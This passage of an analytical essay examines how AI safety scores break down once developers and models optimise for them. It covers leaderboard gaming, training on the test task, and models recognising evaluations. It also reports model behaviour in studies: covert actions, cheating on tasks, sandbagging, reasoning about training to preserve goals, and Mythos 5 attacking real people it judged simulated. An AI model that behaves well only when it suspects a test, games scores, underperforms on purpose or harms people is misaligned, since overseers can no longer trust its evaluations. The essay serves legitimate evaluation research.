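It also matters which developers are good at gaming the score. Frankel and Kartik suggest that online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If AI developers were similar, and the correlation between m and k were −0.5, the score at λ = 2 would explain only 20% of the variation in safety, compared with 44% when the two are unrelated. But the companies with the largest safety teams may also employ the people who understand the tests best. If that made the correlation +0.5, the score would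 explain 69%. Either seems possible, and a regulator couldn't tell which was true from records collected when nobody had a reason to game the score.

The old line mispredicts safety even when nobody can game the test. If k is zero for everyone, g is always zero, and the *measurement relation*, meaning how the score depends on real safety, is the same as before the rule, with score equal to safety plus luck. At λ = 2, score and safety both average 7, but the old line predicts a safety of 6.6 from a score of 7. The prediction is lower than the score because 7 was above average among the developers in the original data, so a score that high was probably partly due to luck. Under the rule, 7 is the average score, so that adjustment no longer applies.

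*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) makes a similar point about scores for how well AI systems explain their outputs. Researchers may validate a score on one set of systems, but once developers build new systems mainly to raise that score, the original set no longer represents the new ones. In the example, this change in population makes the old line's predictions slightly too cautious. With gaming possible again, score-specific work raises the old line's average prediction by 2.4 and the change in population lowers it by 0.4, for a total error of 2.

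### Expected rules and changed motives

Developers respond to the reward they expect, so the *policy regime* includes their expectations as well as the rule in force. Suppose developers think there is an even chance that a rule worth 2 per point will apply by the time their next models are ready. They would plan as if λ were 1, raising average safety to 6 and the average score to 7.5 before any rule existed. A regulator who collected data while a legislature was debating such a rule would be fitting a line to the behavior of developers who had already begun to adapt.

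Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, distinguish between people responding to incentives with their view of the world unchanged and people changing that view. A fuel tax makes people buy less fuel because fuel costs more. It may also make them care more about the environment, or anger them enough to join a boycott. The worked example contains only the first kind of response, because m stays fixed.

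A rule might well change m, developers' own concern for safety. If developers came to regard the pass mark as all that society asked of them, m could fall. Suppose the rule lowered it by 2 for everyone. Average safety would stay at 5, while the average score would still rise to 8. A rule could also strengthen m by making safety a normal part of the job. A regulator can't tell from costs and rewards alone which would happen, and this limits how far it could trust any calculation of this kind.

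### The channels of adaptation

*Developer adaptation* is any change a developer makes because a rule relies on an indicator. The quantity g stands for several practices that distort a score in different ways.

The most obvious way for developers to respond to an indicator is to train towards the test, which they can do without intending to cheat. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI providers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and customers. Gaming was not programmed as a strategy, and no provider could see exactly how the benchmarks weighted different abilities. A gap between scores and customers' satisfaction still appeared when the benchmarks weighted abilities differently from how customers did and providers learned from their own results which investments raised scores fastest. The simulation can only suggest what to look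 for in real markets, but the mechanism is plausible for alignment. A company that always keeps whichever training method gives the lowest lying rate on a test will come to favour methods that suit that test's peculiarities, even if nobody there has read the questions.

The drift is easier when a test stays the same for years. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), makers of safety benchmarks told interviewers they worried about leaked test data, Goodhart's law and saturation (most models scoring near the maximum). Only one regularly updated his benchmark in response.

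A developer can also choose which version of a model to submit. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that Meta entered a version of Llama-4 Maverick on a public leaderboard in April 2025 that was not the version it released. A less blatant method is to test many candidates and report the best result. Dave and colleagues include this in their simulation, which publishes each provider's highest score so far. Luck alone then inflates the scores. If luck in the worked example follows a bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten equally safe candidates will score about 1.5 points above its true level on average.

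A developer can also choose the test conditions, such as the instructions a model receives beforehand, the tools it can use and how long the conversation lasts. A developer might run a deception test with an opening instruction to be honest, then sell the model to businesses that write their own instructions. The score would be accurate for the conditions tested, but it would be a mistake to apply it to other conditions.

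A pass mark changes behaviour in another way, because points above it are worth nothing. Suppose developers may release a model only if it scores 10, and luck doesn't affect the score. Those that fall short will make up the difference with the least effort, which in the example means k units of score-specific work for each unit of safety work. A developer with m = 5 and k = 1.5 would add 2 units of safety work and 3 of score-specific work. One with m = 8 and the same k would add 0.8 and 1.2, and one with m = 5 and k = 4 would add 1 and 4. All three would score 10, with real safety of 7, 8.8 and 6. Among developers that stop at the mark, the score would not indicate which is safer. In practice, luck would lead developers to aim slightly above 10.

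*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can operate. When the rule was vague, about 37% of firms ended up just inside the limit in their actual conduct. When it was precise enough for a computer to check, 41% did. He set the costs so that staying near the limit was profitable, so the simulation shows that clear rules can encourage this behaviour, but not how common it is.

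Developers may also take steps to keep a rule from applying to them. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examined how firms could meet the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose, for instance by fitting a system into an exemption. They found little documentation of firms doing so, which is unsurprising because the law was not yet fully in effect, and argued mostly from precedents in other industries. Such avoidance does not affect the measurement of each tested model, but it changes which models a regulator sees.

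### Other variants of Goodhart's law

People use "Goodhart's law" for several problems, not all of which involve adaptation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants.

In the *regressional* variant, anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. In the worked example, a developer that scored 10 before the rule had an expected safety of 9. Any imperfect measure produces this kind of gap, but it is usually small, and the old line already allows for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a bell curve, the top scorers are merely worse than their scores suggest. When very large errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers are associated with lower real quality.

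The *extremal* variant arises when scores move into a range that nobody has observed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. If past models lied in 5% to 40% of test tasks, their record provides little evidence about a model that lies in 0.1%. That model might be extremely honest, or it might refuse to answer any awkward question.

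In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may find that many windmills slow the wind. Similarly, if a regulator required every developer to run the same lie filter over its model's answers, the test would measure the filter more than the model behind it.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this effect as a regulator adding its metric to an agent's existing goal. The agent then looks for something that raises the metric and was constant or invisible in the earlier data. The worked example has exactly this form. The rule adds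 λ times the score to what developers already wanted, and they respond by changing g, which had always been zero.

These boundaries are loose. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the cobra effect as partly causal, and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) uses the causal label for a model in which an agent behaves differently once it knows how its reports will be scored. The categories also don't match what Goodhart and Lucas originally discussed, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. For example, the test that nobody can game falls under Lucas's argument because developers change their decisions and the old line fails, even though they change them just as the regulator hoped.

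The differences affect what a regulator should do. It can correct for luck with old data, but to interpret scores in a new range it needs observations from that range. Neither remedy works against the cobra effect, for which the regulator needs to know what developers want and how easily they can game the indicators.

### Developers already care about their scores

A sceptic could object that the example's starting point, λ = 0, never existed. Developers publish their safety results, and competitors and customers compare them, so the data from before any rule already reflect score-specific work.

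This is a fair description, but it only partly weakens the argument. Suppose reputation alone makes each point worth 1. In the regulator's records, average safety is then 6, the average score is 7.5, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.67. If a rule adds another 2, λ becomes 3, average safety rises to 8 and the average score to 12.5. The line fitted under reputation alone predicts a safety of about 9.3, an error of 1.3, compared with 2 when the same rule is introduced without reputational pressure. The error is smaller because the old line already reflects the gaming caused by reputation and misses only the additional gaming caused by the rule.

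Lucas compared one rule with another, so he did not need a starting point free of policy either. The argument depends on how much λ changes. If a rule adds almost nothing to the pressure developers already feel, the old line will remain nearly correct and the sceptic will be right. But it is hard to believe that a rule deciding whether a company can sell its main product would add so little, when without the rule a poor published score loses the company only some goodwill.

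Not all market pressure rewards scores. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on a provider's AI and bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge more for a safer model. If those businesses judge safety from experience, their pressure belongs in m, which raises real safety and does not affect g. Only pressure that works through published results belongs in λ. That pressure probably differs between a famous benchmark and an obscure one, so a regulator could learn something about gaming by comparing how well each has predicted problems after release.

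## What happened to AI scores that developers optimised

In the worked example, gaming leaves the ranking intact if it raises every developer's score equally, but changes it if it raises some scores more than others. Real AI developers have competed for years on leaderboards and capability tests, and researchers have measured some of the resulting distortion in scores. There is much less evidence about alignment tests.

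### The Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which system *i* has a strength πᵢ and beats system *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Users write new prompts every day, so developers have no fixed list of questions to memorise.

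*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate of strength, but the best of several ratings is probably high partly by luck.

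To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points for each score, but a company that can discard its worse result benefits from this error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

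Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of private tests. They report the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Testing more versions raises the expected best score, but the simulation is a poor guide to how much. Only some companies could test several versions privately, so the practice could distort the ranking as well as inflate scores. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several versions and the rival could not.

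Private tests also gave companies more of the users' prompts to learn from. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. The prompts were useful because some were repeated. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

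The researchers tested the value of this data by training three copies of a model from the AI company Cohere for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On a set of 500 Arena prompts, the win rate against the same rival model more than doubled, from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

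An AI judge, not human voters, decided the extra wins. They may still reflect better answers, because MMLU doesn't measure whether answers are clearer or better suited to what people ask. But anyone who took the higher win rate for a general improvement would have been wrong.

Most of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They could not see Meta's or Google's private scores. They showed that the leaderboard rewarded selective reporting, but not how many points any company gained from it.

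The leaderboard could also mislead without anyone gaming it. The organisers had quietly stopped entering 205 of the 243 models in new contests, while the mix of prompts kept changing. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's rating therefore reflects only how it did on the prompts people sent before it was retired. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and retired one halfway through such a shift, the models' ranking changed.

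### Training for the test task

A milder and probably far more common practice is to prepare a model for the kind of question in a test without using the questions themselves, for example by adding multiple-choice exercises to the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any such preparation "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

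They compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers separated its effect with this equation:

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + dN

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing, and a is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The quantity of interest is d, the average gap between newer and older models that used the same computing power.

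The researchers then gave every model the same further training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested them again. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Test | Gap before equal training | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science), rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
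| HellaSwag (common sense), rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

ARC and HellaSwag help to explain the gap. Evaluators usually score these benchmarks by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In that format the gap was only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. A larger gap appeared when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, so the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests and had probably not memorised the answers.

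A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of older models on the same exercises. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. When the researchers gave the originals and the copies the same training, both gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

The rankings of model families also changed. On the raw scores, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia did no better than guessing. After equal training, all three families performed similarly for the computing power they had used.

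For a customer who needs multiple-choice questions answered, the newer models really were better, and it doesn't matter what a model could do after more training. But most people read MMLU as a measure of knowledge, and better performance on these tasks doesn't by itself show that the newer models know more.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied how equal training affects model rankings in general. They tested 61 fairly small models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, meaning two benchmarks agreed on roughly 76% of model pairs. After the researchers trained every model for each benchmark, the average was 0.76, or about 88% agreement. Agreement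 rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Equal training therefore produced different rankings, which were more consistent than the originals but not necessarily more accurate. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after equal training, so the procedure may largely measure general ability.

The remedy would also be hard to use for alignment. If evaluators trained every model on deception tasks before testing it for deception, they would change the tendency they were trying to measure. They would learn how easily each model can be taught to pass, which is a capability.

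Some gains survive when all the models get the same preparation for a test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models that developers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, these models beat the one they were built from by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel gave these models and the original the same short training, first on one solved problem and then on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. The average lead almost disappeared, and the original model scored higher than several of the models built from it. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a stronger model, stayed ahead.

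That exception makes the method more credible, because a procedure that erased every difference would be useless. To check whether using the test questions themselves in the preparation affected the results, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of a test and scored them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same.

A contest for fine-tuning language models gives weaker evidence. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) compares entrants' scores on an open set of tasks with their scores on a hidden set. The correlation was −0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other, so the open scores barely predicted the hidden ones. The organisers could not tell whether entrants had trained too narrowly for the open tasks or the hidden tasks required different skills.

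### Rankings that held

Developers normally choose a model's training settings, such as how fast it learns, by checking its performance on a separate validation set. Choosing them on the test set is a well-known mistake. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measures the effect by selecting settings both ways for the same models on five small benchmarks. Tuning on the test set raised test scores, but by no more than they vary between random repeats of the experiment. The ranking of the models stayed the same on three benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, and their scores had differed by far less than the noise.

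The gain was small because the same settings often scored best on both sets, leaving nothing to exploit. Something similar happened in image recognition. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rankings on ImageNet, a benchmark researchers competed on for years, carried over to other collections of images, even though accuracy was often fragile.

These cases resemble the version of the worked example in which everyone games equally well. In the tuning experiment, every model got the same treatment, and no developer had private attempts or better data. With Chatbot Arena and the newer language models, however, some developers had far more access or practice than others. The pattern fits Frankel and Kartik's theoretical result.

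The tuning experiment also differs from alignment testing because its validation and test sets were similar, so settings that worked on one tended to work on the other. A staged deception test is much less similar to a year of real use.

### Safety scores

A safety score can also mislead because it measured something other than safety from the start. In 2024, researchers compared dozens of open models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability. Their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports that about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including tests of truthfulness and of agreement with human preferences. Most bias tests had fairly low correlations, and tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had negative ones. The researchers warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents a gain in capability as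 a gain in safety.

On a benchmark of this kind, a developer can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. The gain may be real, since a more capable model may well make fewer false statements. But capability can also increase danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Scores on one truthfulness test followed capability less closely among weaker models than among stronger ones, so an estimate of the correlation from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

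Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, and for refusal and bias, some pairs of tests gave nearly unrelated or even opposed rankings. The researchers caution that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so disagreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. Still, if a regulator wrote "must perform well on bias" into a rule, which models complied would depend on the test used.

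When scored by accuracy, the popular bias test BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than other bias tests did. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a commercial model.

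Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format was about twice as informative as a shared concept for predicting how closely two benchmarks would agree. A developer who trained for the format could therefore score higher on several unrelated safety tests at once, much as the newer models did with multiple choice.

Tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, held up better. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the over-refusal test OR-Bench clearly measured something other than general capability. A developer under pressure to raise only its refusal score could make its model refuse almost everything, but a regulator who also looked at over-refusal would notice.

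*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for agents, AI systems that act by using tools. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.69 without reading the records, higher than five of the 21 real models. A developer could get this score with almost no effort and without making a model better at recognising unsafe actions, but nobody has shown that one did.

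Models also ranked differently on the two agent tests. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a rank correlation of −0.64 between the two tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. A regulator who oversees a handful of leading developers will always have small samples, and could easily mistake such a coincidence for a sign of gaming.

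AgentHarm scores agreed with a separate test of whether models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. After adjusting for general knowledge, the rank correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with a wide margin of error (+0.17 to +0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement suggests that they track that behaviour rather than safety in general.

These audits compare tests at a single point in time, so they can't show what happened once developers began to optimise for a safety score. Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* comes closer to showing this. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a training task to score highly without doing what the task was meant to teach. In the study, safety training on chat-like prompts improved results on chat-like tests, but misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. An evaluator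 who had only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

A conscientious developer would do safety training, but a model can fail to apply what it learned in other settings, even if it never notices a test. Developers in the worked example know which of their efforts make the model safer and which only raise its score, but in practice they may find out only when someone tests the model in a different setting. This evidence comes from one experiment by one company, so it shows that such a gap can occur, but not how common or large it is in released models.

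### Market pressure and legal pressure

In all these studies, the pressure came from competition or the researchers themselves, so none isolates the effect of a legal rule. EU enforcement began only in August 2026, which leaves little time for a before-and-after comparison.

Legal rules already refer to benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, notes that under the AI Act benchmarks will help to determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough. The researchers reviewed about 110 publications on the flaws of benchmarks and found that gaming was a recurring problem. They chose publications that were mainly about such flaws, so the review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

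Developers can raise a score in the same ways whether a market or a regulator rewards it, such as by training for the test's format or reporting the best of 27 attempts. The amount of distortion may differ, however. Every extra point on a leaderboard may lift a company above a rival, whereas a pass mark gives it no reason to score higher than the mark. But a company just below the mark may have a stronger reason to make more attempts than any leaderboard could provide.

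A regulator also has powers that a website lacks. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena forbid companies from withdrawing scores and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The site can only ask companies to accept these terms, but a law could impose them. A law could also require developers to disclose how far their training data overlap with the tests. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers publish no figures on this, and outsiders can't measure the overlap without seeing the data. In the worked example's terms, a rule that raises λ, the reward per point, could also lower k, the ease of gaming.

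The market evidence is least useful where a rule gives developers a reason to score low. Companies competing for customers want to look capable and have almost no reason to underperform on a leaderboard, so researchers have mostly studied inflated scores. But a company that would face heavier duties if its model proved highly capable has a reason to make it look weaker. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose.

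## When the model itself recognises the test

In Lucas's examples, people change how they spend or invest when policy changes, but an economist doesn't move prices by measuring them. An AI model can respond to the measurement itself, because it reads a test's instructions and files as it works and may conclude that someone has staged them. *Test recognition*, which many researchers call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested.

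Suppose a new model lies far less often than its predecessor in the deception test, but lies to customers just as often. The developer may have trained it on tasks like those in the test so that it would pass, which is the score-specific work described in the worked example. Or the training tasks may have resembled the test by accident, with short staged scenarios and an automatic grader, so the model learned to be honest only in settings like those. Or the model may infer that it is probably in a test and be honest for that reason.

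A regulator can forbid deliberate training for the test or make developers disclose it, and evaluators can expose an unintended habit by using tests that look unlike the training tasks. Neither remedy works on a model that can recognise the new tests as tests. Training can also encourage this kind of inference without anyone wanting it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that models' reasoning about how they are graded and overseen increased over the course of training.

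### How recognition distorts a score

Suppose a model lies in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of the tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects 20% of the tasks in a deception test, it will lie in 8.2% of all the tasks in that test. A successor with the same two lying rates that suspects 96% of the tasks will lie in only 1.4%, so it will pass a rule that bars models above 2%. In actual use, where both models suspect perhaps 5% of tasks are tests, both will lie in about 9.6% of tasks.

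In general, the lying rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by

(t − u) × (L₀ − L₁)

Here t is how often the model suspects a test during testing, u is how often it suspects one in use, L₀ is its lying rate when it does not suspect a test, and L₁ is its lying rate when it does. The score is accurate if suspicion is equally common in testing and in use, or if suspicion does not change the model's behaviour. If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, the test makes it look less safe than it is.

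In the earlier worked example, the measurement relation stayed the same, and the old line failed only because developers changed what they worked on. Here the measurement relation changes as t rises, and t can rise simply because models become more capable, so an indicator could fail before any regulator relied on it. A rule could still make matters worse, because a developer that keeps whichever training method gives the lowest lying rate in the test will keep methods that lower only L₁ as readily as methods that lower both rates, and more readily as t grows.

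### Training against covert actions

In 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers wanted to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a short set of written principles against such conduct before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

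After the training, the models also mentioned more often in their chains of thought that they might be in an evaluation. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the chains of thought. *When AIs Scheme*, a blog summary of the study, reports that misconduct rose when the researchers removed reasoning about being in an evaluation and fell when they inserted it. They concluded that test recognition may account for part of the improvement.

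Test recognition probably doesn't account for most of the fall in o3's covert actions. If o3 suspected a test in half of the runs after training, its rate of covert actions in the other half was at most 0.8%, because the overall rate was 0.4%. That is still a large fall from 13%, provided that the two halves contained similar tasks. But the estimate depends on how often o3 suspected a test, and a model may not write down every suspicion. If o3 suspected a test in 96% of runs, it could have acted covertly in 10% of the rest and still had an overall rate of 0.4%.

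### Recognition rates in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

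Earlier figures were lower, but they measure different things, so the numbers can't be used to establish a trend. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 reasoned about how its task would be graded in 48% of samples. A model can think about grading without suspecting that the test concerns its honesty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for test recognition.

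The 96% also includes every run in which the model *considered* the possibility, so a run in which it wrote "this may be a test, but I should treat it as real" would count. The figure covers only t. If Mythos 5.2 considered just as often that its ordinary work might be a test, t and u would be equal and the score would not be distorted. That seems unlikely, because in an earlier study of sabotage, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from records of actual use when asked. But models may not do this unprompted, so the finding doesn't provide a value for u.

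Counts based on written reasoning can also be too low. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic described rates of test recognition as significant and "not always verbalized". For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined internal activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card, the activations showed signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

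Safety scores are hard for a regulator to interpret when they improve alongside the model's ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but also remarked much more often that it was being tested. The better results could come from less misconduct, more test recognition or both, and a regulator can't tell which from the scores alone.

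XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests. It also reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Settling such disputes requires evidence about L₀ and L₁, which means changing how strongly a model suspects a test while keeping the task the same. One method is to suppress the model's internal activity associated with being tested. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the result quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects. UK AISI reportedly repeated the experiment on another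 model, GLM-5. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, suppressing patterns unrelated to testing changed the rate of blackmail just as much. If so, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The results come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They suggest that the difference between L₀ and L₁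 can change sharply from one model to the next, so a regulator would have to measure it again for each model.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable situations in actual use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. The true purpose and a false purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

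The models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test also had the largest gaps between their behaviour in tests and in use. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might ignore a warning so it can finish the task. This may also explain why one added line affected Fable 5.2 so strongly, since the line announced a test and hinted at its purpose by mentioning behaviour. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests, but few outsiders have the usage data to check.

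Models can also suspect a test when there isn't one. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

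Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing in the scenario is real. This seems right, because a model that attacks people whenever it believes they are simulated is dangerous if it often mistakes real people for simulated ones. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since the suspicion may have caused it.

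### Reasoning about training

Some models also consider how a test or exercise might affect them. In the Apollo Research report *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that this Chinese model occasionally reasons that its actions could become training material for later models. It sometimes considers that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to think this way, and the environments did not mention training.

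GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Their report gives examples but doesn't measure a rate, so it shows that such reasoning occurs without prompting, but not that it is common.

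There is a good case that reasoning of this kind is often harmless. Any capable model infers where its instructions came from, and one that failed to notice an implausible scenario would be worse at its job. A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently, just as office workers who realise that an alarm is a drill still walk down the stairs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that reasoning about oversight is not harmful in itself and accompanies both good and bad behaviour. On this view, the 96% mostly shows that Mythos 5.2 is perceptive and that the institute's test was recognisable.

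That may well be correct about the model's motives, but it doesn't restore the lost information. Suppose a model completes 500 test tasks without lying. Ordinarily, an evaluator could be 95% confident that its true lying rate on such tasks is below about 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 20 tasks directly show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the evaluator can be 95% confident only that L₀ is below about 14%.

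## How large the breakdown has been in other fields

No regulator has yet made the release of an AI model depend on an alignment score, so nobody can measure how much less accurate the score would become under such a rule. Mortgage lenders, banks and carmakers have for years had strong financial reasons to respond to scores and models, and researchers have compared those indicators with what later happened. In all three fields the indicators came to understate risk or pollution substantially, in one case by more than half. Economists looking for the same effect in monetary policy mostly found much smaller changes.

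### American mortgages

A mortgage lender can use *hard information* about an applicant, such as a credit score, which an outsider can easily verify. It can also collect *soft information*, which a loan officer learns by asking questions, such as whether the applicant's employer is about to close. Soft information takes time to gather, and an outsider can't check it.

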